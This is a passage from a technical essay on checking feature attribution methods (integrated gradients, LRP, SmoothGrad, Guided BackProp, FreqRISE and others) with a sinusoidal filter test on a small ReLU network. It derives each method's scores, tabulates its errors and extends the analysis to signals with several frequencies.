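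The root mean square is the better rule when the number of phases is limited. The table compares the two rules for the average filter at 4 Hz, using evenly spaced phases.

| Phases used | Gain from the mean absolute score | Gain from the root mean square |
|---|---|---|
| Four, starting at 0 | 0.785 | 0.707 |
| Four, starting at 1/8 cycle | 0.555 | 0.707 |
| Eight, starting at 0 | 0.670 | 0.707 |

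The first two estimates from absolute scores, 0.785 and 0.555, are the same wrong gains that the ReLU network gives at 4 Hz, because both calculations average a rectified wave at only four points. The squared scores contain cos² ψ = ½ + ½ cos 2ψ, and the second term averages to exactly zero over any three or more evenly spaced phases.

Two probes are enough if they are a quarter of a cycle apart. One score is then ab cos ψ and the other is ±ab sin ψ, so the square root of the sum of their squares is ab. The two scores also determine ψ, and therefore the filter's phase shift θ. The ReLU network's output is ab/π, which does not depend on θ. The linear model can therefore distinguish the average from the difference at 4 Hz, even though their gains are equal there.

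### What attribution methods give on a linear model

For a linear model f(x) = w·x = Σ w_i x_i, most common attribution methods reduce to one of two formulas. Gradient-based sensitivity methods give the weights w_i, and contribution methods give the products w_i x_i.

The gradient is w. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, so it also gives w. Gradient times input and integrated gradients (IG) with a zero baseline both give w_i x_i. With another baseline x′, IG gives w_i(x_i − x′_i).

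Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output backwards through the model, dividing each unit's share among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. A linear model has only one such step. Input i contributes w_i x_i to the output y, so it receives the fraction w_i x_i / y of y, which gives it a relevance score of w_i x_i. Vielhaben and colleagues use this result to convert LRP scores for time points into scores for frequencies, since the inverse Fourier transform is linear.

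In practice, LRP adds a small number ε to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, which multiplies every score by |y|/(|y| + ε). For a sinusoid at a phase of 3/8, the average filter adds two opposite samples and outputs zero. IG over time gives the samples −0.354 and +0.354, while LRP with ε gives both zero.

Occlusion sets one feature to zero and records the drop in output, which is w_i x_i. The Shapley value switches the features on one at a time in every possible order and averages the change from each feature. In a linear model that change is w_i x_i in every order, so the average is also w_i x_i. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* (Ancona, Öztireli and Gross, 2019) lists this agreement between methods as a formal result. The paper puts the limit for exact Shapley values on a general model at about 20 to 25 features. A 64-sample window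 would have about 18 billion billion subsets to evaluate, so the agreement saves a great deal of computing.

Researchers disagree about which of the two formulas a good explanation should give. In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) propose, as a sanity check, that a method should recover the model itself whenever the model is as simple as the explanation. By this test, the gradient and SmoothGrad pass on linear models, while IG, gradient times input and occlusion fail because they give w_i x_i. They confirmed this on 100 test points with a linear regression that predicts life expectancy. The result for these methods already follows from the algebra, so the experiment mainly checks the software.

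*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of why someone might want the products instead of the weights. A model predicts a person's capital in ten years as 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts put into two investments. The weights show that the next dollar should go into the second investment. But if the person has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first contributes $105,000 and the second $10,000. The weights and the products therefore rank the investments in opposite orders, and both rankings are useful.

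A filter's gain is a property of its weights, whereas IG gives the products of weights and inputs. The sinusoidal test can still recover the gain at each probed frequency, because the experimenter can divide by the known input amplitude. The gradient of a linear model needs no frequency sweep. For the one-sample model, the gradient's real and imaginary parts in bin k combine to a magnitude of b/√N. Multiplying by √N, which is 8 for the 64-sample window, gives the complete gain curve from one gradient calculation, even if the input signal is all zeros.

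### Errors that a linear model exposes

A linear model is useful for finding mistakes in formulas and code because the correct scores are known exactly. For example, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* mistakenly gives the IG scores for a linear model as (x_i − x′_i) × w_i/2. With w = (1, 1), x = (2, 3) and a zero baseline, this formula gives (1, 1.5) instead of the correct (2, 3), so the scores sum to 2.5 when the output is 5.

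The stray ½ comes from the integral. The slope of w·x is w at every point on the path, but the paper integrates αw, and α averages ½ between 0 and 1. Differentiating f(x′ + α(x − x′)) with respect to the original input x, instead of the point on the path, produces an extra α. The usual notation for IG makes this mistake easy. The error does not affect the observation that IG has the same form as gradient times input on a linear model, and a constant factor would not change the paper's rank correlations.

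A programmer can make the same mistake by asking the library for the gradient with respect to the wrong variable. If the program uses n steps along the path, starting at i = 1, the scores are (n + 1)/(2n) times their correct values. This factor is 0.51 for 50 steps but exactly 1 for a single step, so a test with one step would not reveal the error.

In the sinusoidal test, the wrong factor would give a score of about 0.156 instead of 0.312 for the average filter at 1 Hz. Reading only one of the two conjugate bins would give the same score. The sum over the whole map distinguishes the two mistakes, because it is still 0.312 if the experimenter has only missed a bin. Rescaling the measured curve to fit the filter's response would hide both mistakes, so the experimenter has to fix the conversion factor π/a in advance.

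Other published formulas contain errors that a linear model would reveal. Ancona and colleagues print the second investment's contribution as $1,000, which would leave $9,000 of the predicted $115,000 unexplained. Vielhaben and colleagues print the phase with the wrong sign when they combine their separate formulas for the real and imaginary parts of a frequency's score. For the average filter at 4 Hz, this error would produce exactly the difference filter's scores. It has no effect at phase zero, which is another reason to vary the phase. Their combined formula also omits the factor 1/√N, so in a 64-sample window its scores would add up to eight times the output.

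Linear models can also be used to test methods that estimate their scores by sampling, such as LIME, which fits a linear model to the outputs for altered copies of an input, and SHAP, which approximates Shapley values. In *Can local explanation techniques explain linear additive models?*, Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2023) tested both on 40 tabular datasets, using the terms of each model's own sum as the correct scores. Both methods passed on linear regression but often failed on logistic regression and naive Bayes, two classifiers that also add up one term per feature. The number of samples and the preparation of the data affected the results, so a program can give inaccurate scores even if its formula holds in theory.

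### Methods that a linear model cannot separate

*Learning How to Explain Neural Networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017) argues that explanation methods should work on linear models before anyone trusts them on deep networks. Its analysis includes the w²-rule, a variant of LRP that differs from the rest on a linear model. The rule divides the output in proportion to the squared weights and ignores the size of each feature. The table compares it with the other formulas for w = (1, 1) and x = (2, 3).

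| Method | Scores | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad | (1, 1) | 2 |
| Gradient times input, zero-baseline IG, basic LRP, occlusion, Shapley values | (2, 3) | 5 |
| IG with baseline (2, 0) | (0, 3) | 3 |
| LRP with the w²-rule | (2.5, 2.5) | 5 |

The w²-rule, applied to the Fourier coefficients of the one-sample model, would give every bin a score proportional to b², even bins where the sinusoid has no energy. A single map would then have the shape of the squared gain curve for any input with a nonzero output, but it would not correctly show which frequencies contributed to that output.

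Testing more linear models this way cannot distinguish the five methods in the second row, but the methods differ on nonlinear functions. For f(x) = sin(πx) at x = 1, occlusion gives a score of zero because the two outputs it compares are both zero, while gradient times input gives −π. Han and colleagues use such sine functions to show that methods which switch features off can miss an oscillation between a feature's actual value and its reference value. Sarpong and Commey advise tracing such disagreements to the methods' axioms, their treatment of absent features, or the path they follow. On a linear model with a zero reference, these differences don't affect the scores in the second row.

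Agreement between methods does not prove that a model is linear either. In 2017, Ancona and colleagues found that five methods were equivalent on a shallow network that classified film reviews, and inferred that the network was behaving almost linearly. That inference is plausible, but their formal claim that the methods agree in this way only on linear behaviour is too strong. The function ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) is not linear, yet gradient times input, zero-baseline IG, basic LRP, DeepLIFT (a related method that compares activations with a reference) and occlusion all give feature i the score ReLU(x_i).

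A linear test can even pass a method with a known defect. Guided BackProp's maps barely change when researchers randomise a network's weights. The method computes a gradient but discards negative values at each ReLU on the backward pass. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* treats it as undefined on a linear model, but Kindermans and colleagues apply it to one. With no ReLUs, it discards nothing and gives the same scores as the gradient.

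## Which explanation methods pass, and how much of the agreement is guaranteed?

Kechris and colleagues ran the sinusoidal test on only one method, their own frequency-domain IG. The test network is small enough that we can work out what other methods would return. Unless a source is named, the derivations and figures below were worked out this way, not taken from published experiments. A method passes if its score at each probed frequency, multiplied by the same conversion factor across the whole sweep, equals the filter's gain.

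### Two properties that force the result

Suppose each frequency counts as one feature, so that a conjugate pair of bins receives a single score. A method must then return ab/π at the probed frequency if it has two properties:

1. Completeness: the scores add up to f(x) − f(0).
2. Missingness: a feature that has the same value in the input and the baseline scores zero.

The proof is the same as for frequency-domain IG, because that argument uses only missingness and completeness. Missingness gives every absent frequency a score of zero, so by completeness the probed frequency's score equals the whole output, which is ab/π apart from sampling errors.

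Both properties are standard requirements. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP, lists them among three desirable properties and calls completeness "local accuracy". The third, consistency, requires that a feature's score not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination with the others. Sarpong and Commey explain that all three are necessary to single out Shapley values for a general model. For a pure tone, the first two allow only one set of scores.

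Sundararajan and colleagues remark that when the input and baseline differ in one variable, completeness makes that variable's score equal to the change in output. This also requires missingness, which gives absent frequencies a score of zero, because a method that moved half the score to an absent frequency would still be complete. IG has missingness because it multiplies each feature's average slope by the feature's change from baseline, which is zero for an absent frequency. IG along a curved path also has missingness if the path keeps the absent frequencies at zero, so the test cannot help anyone choose between such paths.

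Kechris and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that their version of IG "faithfully reflects the inner mechanisms" of a simple network. They contrast this with *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, where IG on a one-layer image network behaves like an edge detector. But their proof depends on the network's inner mechanisms only through its output, so any other method with the two properties would return the same scores, however it computed them.

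### A passing method that never looks inside the model

A deliberately trivial explainer shows how little the test requires. It runs the model once and divides the output among the frequency bins in proportion to their power in the input:

s_k = f(x) × |z_k|² / Σ |z_j|².

The scores add up to f(x), and a bin with no power gets a score of zero, so the explainer has both properties. It uses no gradients or weights, so it would work the same way if the model were a black box or a lookup table.

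For a 1 Hz cosine of amplitude 1 and phase zero, the network with the two-tap average outputs 0.314. The explainer assigns all of this output to 1 Hz, which gives an estimated gain of 0.987 against a true gain of 0.981. At 4 Hz it returns 0.250 and an estimated gain of 0.785, which matches frequency-domain IG exactly, including the sampling errors. A plot of its scores over the two response curves would look the same as the published plot.

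The experimenter could also skip attribution and plot π times the network's output against frequency. This is an ordinary sine sweep, which engineers use to measure filters, with the factor of π converting the network's mean output to an amplitude. The gain curve in the published plot is therefore a correct measurement of the filter, but it can be obtained from the network's output alone.

A frequency attribution map may reflect how much power the input has at each frequency rather than how the filter responds. In *FreqRISE*, Brüsch, Wickstrøm and colleagues (2024) tested frequency maps on spoken digits by deleting the highest-scoring features, and compared this with deleting features in order of amplitude. In one example, they noticed that LRP seemed to rank parts of the recording by amplitude, which they considered not very useful as an explanation. A pure tone cannot expose this fault,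 because the only frequency with any power is also the only one that can affect the output. The test signal needs at least two frequencies, one of which the filter blocks.

### Time maps have the same total

Time-domain IG is also complete, so its 64 scores for the same tone add up to the network's output too. Summing each time map and plotting the sums against frequency therefore gives the same curve as frequency-domain IG. Any evidence that one domain is better must come from where the scores fall, not from their totals.

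For the 1 Hz cosine, the time map with the average filter has a total score of 0.314 over 28 samples, seven around each crest. No sample has a score above 0.016. With the difference filter, the total is 0.0625 and only eight samples have a nonzero score, one at each crest and one at each trough. Both frequency maps have a single peak at 1 Hz and differ only in its height.

The single peak is easier to read than 28 small scores, which helps people who think in frequencies. But the peak is at 1 Hz because the input contains no other frequency, so its location gives no information about the filter. On this tone, the time maps show more of the difference between the filters, although few readers could recognise a low-pass filter from them.

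A time map can even be the raw material for a frequency map. Frehr, Pelayo and colleagues (2026), in *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers*, use a conversion with three steps:

1. Divide each sample's score R(t) by the sample's value x(t), which gives a ratio c(t).
2. Apply the transpose of the inverse transform to these ratios.
3. Multiply each result by the signal's coefficient at that frequency.

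The conversion preserves the total because summing over frequencies reconstructs the signal, so the converted scores add up to Σ c(t) x(t), which equals Σ R(t). Kechris and colleagues derive the corresponding formula for IG and present it as equivalent to their own method.

The equivalence needs a qualification for samples that are zero. Their IG scores are also zero, so dividing the score by the sample cannot recover the slope. In practice, programs add a small constant to the denominator, which makes the ratio zero. This affects half the samples of a 4 Hz cosine with phase zero. A pure tone's score doesn't change, because it weights each slope by the tone's value at that sample, and that value is zero wherever the slope is lost. In a mixed signal, two oscillations can cancel at a sample where neither is zero, and the conversion then loses a slope that contributes to both of their scores.

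### Methods that must return ab/π

Gradient times input passes for this network because the network has no bias. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2021) proves that zero-baseline IG equals gradient times input divided by k if multiplying the input by any positive number α multiplies the output by α^k, for some k of at least 1. The test network has k = 1, and putting the inverse Fourier transform in front of it does not change that. For the product of two numbers, k = 2, which is why gradient times input gave (6, 6) at the input (2, 3) while IG gave (3, 3). If the test network squared its filtered signal instead of applying a ReLU, gradient times input would return a²b², twice the output.

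A bias breaks both this equality and the scores' proportionality to the gain. Suppose the layer subtracts 0.5 before the ReLU and the filtered wave has amplitude 1. The output falls from 0.318 to 0.109, while gradient times input gives 0.276. IG still equals the output, as completeness requires, but the output is proportional to the gain only in a network without a bias. Multiplying either score by π therefore gives a poor estimate of the gain, and any filtered wave with an amplitude below 0.5 scores zero with both methods.

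Several other methods return the same scores as IG on the test network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* cites the result that LRP and DeepLIFT reduce to gradient times input for ReLU networks with no biases and a zero baseline. Shapley values have completeness and missingness by definition. Occlusion is not complete in general, but it passes on a pure tone because removing the one frequency present leaves the all-zero signal, so the output drops by ab/π, and removing an absent frequency changes nothing.

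Passing the test therefore does not distinguish between these methods, because they differ in how they divide an output among features that act together, and a pure tone has only one active feature.

### The plain gradient and Guided BackProp

The gradient does not have either property, and its map looks quite different. Let the gate g(t) be 1 where the filtered signal is positive and 0 elsewhere. The slope of the output with respect to sample s is then

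∂f/∂x(s) = (1/N) Σ w_n g(s + n).

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* gives the same kind of formula for an image network with a 3 × 3 filter. For a sinusoid, the gate is a square wave that is open half the time. If u is the angle of the filtered wave, the gate has the Fourier series

g = ½ + (2/π) × (cos u − ⅓ cos 3u + ⅕ cos 5u − …).

Computing the gradient passes this square wave backwards through the filter, which multiplies each component by the filter's gain at that frequency. The gradient therefore contains a constant and odd multiples of the probed frequency, although the input contains only the probed frequency. The table gives the strength of each component, |Σ ∂f/∂x(t) e^(−jωt)|, for a 1 Hz cosine of phase zero.

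| Frequency | Average filter | Difference filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 Hz | 0.500 | 0 |
| 1 Hz, the probe | 0.314 | 0.0625 |
| 3 Hz | 0.094 | 0.0625 |
| 5 Hz | 0.042 | 0.0625 |
| 7 Hz | 0.012 | 0.0625 |

With the average filter, the largest response is at zero frequency. With the difference filter, four frequencies tie, so a reader could not tell which one the experimenter had used. They tie because the difference filter responds only where the gate opens or closes, which turns the square wave into a row of spikes of alternating sign. Such a row contains the odd multiples of its fundamental frequency in equal strength. This response to the gate's edges is the one-dimensional counterpart of the edge detection in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*.

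These extra responses are correct, because adding a small constant to the 1 Hz wave would raise the output of the network with the average filter. The gradient measures sensitivity to small changes in the input, including changes at frequencies the signal lacks, whereas IG divides up the output the signal actually produced.

Whether the gradient passes depends on how the experimenter reads the map. The map's strength at the probed frequency is b/π whatever the input amplitude, so multiplying it by π gives the gain, and an experimenter who looked only at that frequency would pass the gradient. Summing the gradient over all time samples instead gives H(0)/2 for nearly every probe, which is 0.5 for the average filter and zero for the difference filter. The sum is the safest rule for IG, but for the gradient it removes all information about the probed frequency.

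Guided BackProp differs from the gradient only when negative values reach a ReLU on the backward pass. In the test network, average pooling sends the positive value 1/N back to every ReLU, so the two maps are identical.

If a later layer multiplies the pooled output by a negative number, every gradient arriving at the ReLUs is negative, and Guided BackProp returns a map of zeros. Suppose the model's output is the difference filter's channel minus the average filter's channel, as it might be for a "fast" score. For the 1 Hz cosine, the output is 0.0625 − 0.314 = −0.252, and frequency-domain IG returns −0.252 at 1 Hz. Guided BackProp returns only the difference filter's gradient, with a value of +0.0625 at 1 Hz, and omits the average filter, which made the output negative. The published setup would not reveal this defect because it examines each channel separately.

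### SmoothGrad and the squared gain

SmoothGrad returns the square of the gain when its copies of the input contain enough noise. If each sample receives independent normal noise with standard deviation σ, the noise at each position after the filter has standard deviation s = σ √(Σ w_n²), which is 0.707σ for both running filters. The gate at position t is open when the filtered signal plus noise is positive, which happens with probability Φ(y(t)/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Averaging over many copies therefore turns the hard gate into a smooth one.

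When s is large compared with the filtered wave, Φ is almost a straight line near its centre:

Φ(y/s) ≈ ½ + y / (s√(2π)).

A hard gate always swings between 0 and 1, however weak the filtered wave is. The smooth gate swings in proportion to the amplitude of that wave, ab. Sending it back through the filter multiplies it by b again, so the strength at the probed frequency is

ab² / (2s√(2π)).

The odd multiples disappear because a straight line creates no new frequencies, but the constant H(0)/2 remains. The noise level s is the same at every frequency, so no single factor can convert b² back to b. A gain of 0.1 appears as 0.01 relative to a frequency with a gain of 1.

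Typical noise levels lie between the two extremes. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) used 10% noise in examples. The survey *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021) reports that noise levels of 10% to 20% of the input range produced sharper maps, and *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) uses 5% to 20% with about 50 copies. A sinusoid of amplitude 1 has a range of 2, so 10% corresponds to σ = 0.2. The table shows what SmoothGrad would return for the running filters with unlimited copies, scaled so that a gain of 1 appears as 1.

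| True gain | No noise | 10% noise | 20% noise | Very large noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.483 | 0.419 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.042 | 0.023 | 0.01 |

At ordinary noise levels, SmoothGrad matches the filter's gain closely at frequencies the filter passes but is too low at those it nearly blocks. Noise that is small relative to the input can still be large relative to a wave that the filter has reduced to a tenth of its size. SmoothGrad then gives 0.042 instead of 0.1. This error is hard to see on a linear plot because both values are close to zero, but it would be obvious on a decibel scale.

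### Masking methods

FreqRISE, the method of Brüsch and colleagues, needs no gradients. It keeps or removes each frequency at random, runs the model on the rebuilt signal, and repeats this thousands of times. The score of a frequency is the expected output given that the mask keeps it:

R_k = E[f(masked x) | bin k kept].

When the input is a pure tone, the masked signal is either the whole tone or silence. If the mask keeps the tone, the output is ab/π, which is therefore the score at the probed frequency. Keeping an absent frequency has no effect, and the mask keeps the tone with probability p, so an absent frequency scores p × ab/π. Brüsch and colleagues use p = 0.5, so every absent frequency scores half as much as the frequency that produced the entire output.

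For the 1 Hz cosine and the average filter, the FreqRISE map has 0.314 at 1 Hz and 0.157 at each of the other 32 frequencies. The scores add up to 17 times the output. FreqRISE still passes when the map is read at the probed frequency, because the peak is correct and the scores at the other frequencies rise and fall with it. But a reader of the map would conclude that 32 frequencies absent from the input all mattered.

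Brüsch and colleagues acknowledge that FreqRISE cannot assign zero relevance, and they describe the floor as typically close to zero. The floor is the average output under random masking, so it is low only if most masks destroy the prediction. On their synthetic signals of 2,560 samples, the FreqRISE maps had an entropy of 7.09. With natural logarithms, a flat map over 1,281 frequencies would have an entropy of 7.16, so the floor contributed far more total relevance than the peaks. Setting all but the top 0.3% of scores to zero reduced the entropy to 1.17.

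Finite sampling adds a smaller error. The program divides by the expected number of masks that keep a frequency instead of the actual number. With 3,000 masks, this alone gives the peak a standard error of 1.8%, even though the output is the same every time the tone is present. Dividing by the actual number would make the peak exact.

The floor also disappears if the experimenter takes the expected output when the mask keeps bin k and subtracts the expected output when the mask removes it. This difference is ab/π at the probed frequency and zero elsewhere. Frehr and colleagues instead use what they call energy masking, which sets the scores to zero wherever the signal's own coefficient is below a threshold. LRP does not need this step when the threshold is zero, because it already gives zero-valued coefficients no relevance. Energy masking makes FreqRISE pass completely on a pure tone, but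 the zeros then come from the input, as they do in the trivial explainer.

Frehr and colleagues' own method learns a mask instead of sampling one. It searches for numbers between 0 and 1, one per coefficient, that keep as little of the signal as possible while leaving the model's prediction unchanged. Suppose an experimenter applied this idea to the test network and required the output to stay the same. For a pure tone, the output is proportional to the mask value at the tone, so that value must be 1 whether the filter's gain is 0.9 or 0.1. Apart from the effect of the method's bias toward smooth masks, the map would locate the tone perfectly at every frequency, but the curve over the sweep would be flat. The method would fail because its scores do not measure output size, though that doesn't matter if the user only wants to know which frequencies the prediction depends on.

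### Two meanings of frequency

Some recent work on the "spectral" properties of gradient explanations uses the word "frequency" in a different sense from the sinusoidal test. In the test, a signal's frequency measures how fast its values oscillate from one sample to the next. In the other sense, frequency is a property of the model as a function of its input, and measures how fast the output oscillates as the value of one sample or pixel changes. For example, sin(10x₁) has a high frequency in this second sense even if the input is a constant signal. A two-tap difference filter responds most strongly to high-frequency signals, but its output changes linearly with the value of each sample.

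Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, study the frequencies of the model as a function, and warn readers not to confuse them with the spatial frequencies of image processing. They show that taking a gradient multiplies each component of the function by its frequency, so the gradient acts as a high-pass filter. Adding noise acts as a low-pass filter. For the version of SmoothGrad that squares the gradients, the combined weight on frequency ω is

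ω² e^(−8π²σ²ω²),

which selects a band that depends on the noise level. For σ = 0.2 the weight peaks at about 0.56 cycles per unit of input value, a quantity that cannot be converted to hertz. They conclude that changing σ can change which pixels seem important.

Their terms describe a different kind of frequency, so applying them to the sinusoidal test would give false predictions. With the difference filter, SmoothGrad favours fast signals, although its description as a low-pass operation suggests it would favour slow ones. The filter's gain at 1 Hz is 0.195, but with very large noise SmoothGrad gives 0.038, compared with 1 at 8 Hz, which makes the high-pass filter seem even more high-pass than it is. This happens because the noise smooths the kink in the ReLU, and which signals are understated as a result depends only on the filter.

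The two kinds of frequency are still connected. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) define both and argue that, for inputs whose neighbouring values are similar, such as images, sharp transitions in the model produce fine detail in its gradient maps. To test this, they trained networks with a smoothed ReLU. On one image network, the average spatial frequency of the gradient map fell from 0.390 to 0.202 on their scale.

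The test network shows the same effect on a small scale. The ReLU's sharp kink produces the square-wave gate, whose odd harmonics appear in the gradient at 3, 5 and 7 Hz, and smoothing the kink removes them. But their theorem covers only the high-frequency ends of the two spectra, and they caution that it may not describe behaviour near zero frequency, so it cannot predict a filter's gain at 1 Hz or 4 Hz.

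In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024) also study signal frequency, but in the attribution map. They found that gradient-based maps of images contain more fine detail than maps from methods that use only the model's inputs and outputs. They traced much of this to max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each patch, and to striding, which skips positions. To remedy this, they low-pass filter the gradient, with a cutoff chosen for each network and method.

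The test network has no max-pooling or striding, so it lacks these artefacts. Filtering its gradient would multiply each reading by the repair filter's gain. If the repair filter had a cutoff at 4 Hz, the difference filter would appear to block the frequencies it passes best. A repair that improves maps of photographs could therefore make a method fail the sinusoidal test.

### What a pass rules out

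Completeness and missingness guarantee the result mathematically, but a program may implement the method incorrectly. The test is most useful for finding such errors, and it works better as two separate comparisons. The first compares the score at the probed frequency with the network's output, f(x). For a method with both properties, the two should agree to rounding error, provided the program computes IG's integral accurately, which a single step does here. The second multiplies the output by π/a and compares it with the gain, which checks the network and the choice of frequencies but involves no attribution. If the two comparisons were combined, the sampling error at 4 Hz, which is 11% at phase zero, could hide a smaller mistake in the code.

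Mismatched transforms show up in the first comparison. If the program omits the factor 1/√N from the forward transform but keeps it in the inverse, the rebuilt signal is eight times too large in a 64-sample window, and the score at 1 Hz with the average filter is about 2.5 instead of 0.31. A program that misnumbers its bins returns zero at the probed frequency.

The sign of the imaginary part of the library's gradient must be reversed. Forgetting to do this multiplies the score by about cos 2φ, where φ is the starting phase. The mistake goes unnoticed at φ = 0, but the score falls to zero when φ is an eighth of a cycle and has the wrong sign when φ is a quarter of a cycle.

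Methods that ignore the model also fail the test. An edge detector, which *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* compares with attribution methods, depends only on the input, as does a map of the input's power. Such methods must return the same scores for both filters, but the correct scores at 1 Hz are about 0.31 and 0.06. Using two filters therefore strengthens the test, but only at frequencies where their gains differ. At 4 Hz, both gains are 0.707, so comparing the filters would not reveal a method that ignores them.

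The experimenter has to collect the raw scores before rescaling them for display. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* normalises each map to the range from −1 to 1, a common practice for images, and notes that this usually hides the fact that IG scores add up to the output. For pure tones, this normalisation would give every frequency-domain IG map a single peak of height 1, so the gain curve would be flat.

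## Does the result hold for signals with several frequencies?

A linear filter's responses to single sinusoids determine its response to every signal, because any window of samples is a sum of sinusoids and the filter's output is the sum of its responses to each one. A ReLU doesn't preserve sums in this way. For example, its outputs for 1 and −1 are 1 and 0, which add up to 1, but its output for their sum is 0. A sweep of single sinusoids therefore completely describes the filter inside the test network, but it doesn't completely describe how the network responds to signals with several frequencies.

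Kechris and colleagues derive the score ab/π only for a single sinusoid, although the pulse recordings they go on to explain are mixtures. In *DC is all you need*, they analyse a ReLU applied to a sum of sinusoids. They write |y| as the square root of y², and squaring a sum creates oscillations at the sums and differences of the original frequencies. Expanding the square root as a series then gives a mean that depends on all the amplitudes jointly. They do not work out how much of that mean an attribution method would assign to each frequency, so the derivations below do this from the definitions.

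### Two equal tones

Let the filtered signal be

y(t) = A cos u + B cos v,

where A and B are the amplitudes of the two tones after the filter, and u and v are their angles at time t. Suppose the frequencies are unrelated, so that over a long window every combination of u and v occurs equally often. The output is the mean of ReLU(y), which is half the mean of |y| because y itself averages to zero.

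If both amplitudes are 1, the sum becomes a product:

cos u + cos v = 2 cos((u + v)/2) × cos((u − v)/2).

The two cosines on the right vary independently, and the absolute value of each averages 2/π. The mean of |y| is therefore 2 × (2/π)² = 8/π², and the output is half of that, 4/π² = 0.405. Each tone alone would give 1/π = 0.318, so if the separate outputs added, the total would be 0.637.

The IG scores add up to 0.405 by completeness. The two tones play identical roles, so each scores 0.203. Multiplying that score by π, as in the sinusoidal test, would give an estimated gain of 0.637 instead of 1.

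### A weak tone beside a strong one

IG divides the output among the tones using the ReLU's gate g(t), which is 1 where y(t) is positive and 0 elsewhere. Each tone's score is the mean of g(t) times that tone's part of y(t). When a tone is the only input, the gate is open exactly when that part is positive. In a mixture, the gate is sometimes open when the tone's part is negative and closed when it is positive, so adding other frequencies can lower a tone's score in this network but never raise it above ab/π.

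The loss is severe for a weak tone, because the strong one controls the gate. Suppose B is much smaller than A. The strong wave crosses zero twice per cycle, with a slope of A per radian. If the weak tone has the value s at a crossing, it moves the crossing by about s/A radians. A positive s keeps the gate open longer and a negative s closes it sooner, so either way the weak tone gains about s × s/A. Two crossings in each 2π radians contribute s²/(πA) on average, and the mean of s² is B²/2. The weak tone's score is therefore

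B²/(2πA).

With A = 1 and B = 0.1, the score is 0.0016. The same tone alone would score B/π = 0.032, twenty times as much.

Exact values for any two amplitudes require the complete elliptic integrals

K = ∫ dθ/√(1 − k² sin²θ) and E = ∫ √(1 − k² sin²θ) dθ,

both taken from 0 to π/2, with k = B/A and B no larger than A. The stronger tone's score is (2A/π²) E, and the weaker tone's score is (2A/π²) [E − (1 − k²)K]. The table gives the results for A = 1. In the last column, both input tones have amplitude 1, so B is the filter's true gain at the weaker tone.

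| B | Weaker tone alone | Weaker tone in the mixture | Stronger tone in the mixture | Gain estimated for the weaker tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.318 | 0.203 | 0.203 | 0.637 |
| 0.5 | 0.159 | 0.041 | 0.297 | 0.129 |
| 0.2 | 0.064 | 0.0064 | 0.315 | 0.020 |
| 0.1 | 0.032 | 0.0016 | 0.318 | 0.005 |

The scores in each mixture don't trace the gain curve, even though they are correct in the sense that they add up to the output and use the network's true slopes. For two input tones of equal amplitude with gains of 1 and 0.1, the scores differ by a factor of about 200 instead of 10. An experimenter who expected a score of ab/π for each tone would reject a correct program.

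Electrical engineers solved the same problem long before neural networks used the ReLU. *New Results in the Calculation of Modulation Products* (1933) defines a half-wave linear rectifier as a device that passes positive voltages in proportion and blocks negative ones, which is a ReLU up to a constant factor. In *Note on Relations Between Elliptic Integrals and Schlömilch Series*, Bennett (1932) expanded the rectifier's response to two sinusoids as a double Fourier series whose coefficients are made of elliptic integrals. His results include E and E − (1 − k²)K, the same combinations that divide the output between the two tones here. The bibliography of *Multiple Fourier analysis in rectifier problems* lists tables of these coefficients, which other engineers later published under the name Bennett functions.

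### Related frequencies

The phases of two tones matter if one frequency is a simple multiple of the other. Suppose a filtered 1 Hz wave has amplitude 1 and a filtered 3 Hz wave has amplitude 0.1. If both waves peak together, the 3 Hz wave never changes the sign of the total, so the gate is open for exactly the positive half of the 1 Hz cycle. The 3 Hz wave completes three half-waves in that time, two negative and one positive, so the 3 Hz wave's score is −0.1/(3π) = −0.0106. Inverting the 3 Hz wave changes its score to +0.0106.

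The IG score is negative because adding the 3 Hz wave in that position lowers the network's output from 0.318 to 0.308. It doesn't mean that the filter blocks 3 Hz or reverses its sign. In this example, the mean after the ReLU is 0.308 or 0.329 depending on the phase. Kechris and colleagues conclude in *DC is all you need* that this mean depends only on the amplitudes of the oscillations, which is true of unrelated frequencies but not of the ones here.

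Real signals often contain such multiples. Kechris and colleagues model a clean pulse recording as a wave at the heart rate plus a weaker wave at exactly twice that frequency. In the test network, a filtered second wave of amplitude 0.1 beside a first of amplitude 1 would score from 0 to 0.0031, depending on their relative phase.

Sampling causes a similar problem even without a simple ratio. The two-tap average has gains of 0.981 at 1 Hz and 0.098 at 7.5 Hz, so these frequencies suit a test of a strong and a weak tone. In the 64-sample window, with both input phases set to zero, the 7.5 Hz tone scores exactly zero. The filtered 1 Hz wave has only 16 samples per cycle, and none of them comes within 0.098 of zero, so the weaker tone cannot open or close the gate. Averaging over independent random starting phases for the two tones removes both kinds of error and gives the expected 0.0016.

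### Many tones

With many unrelated tones, none of them dominant, the filtered signal has nearly a normal distribution. If the filtered amplitudes are A₁, A₂ and so on, its variance is σ² = ½ Σ A_i². The mean of a normal variable after a ReLU is σ/√(2π), so the score of tone i is

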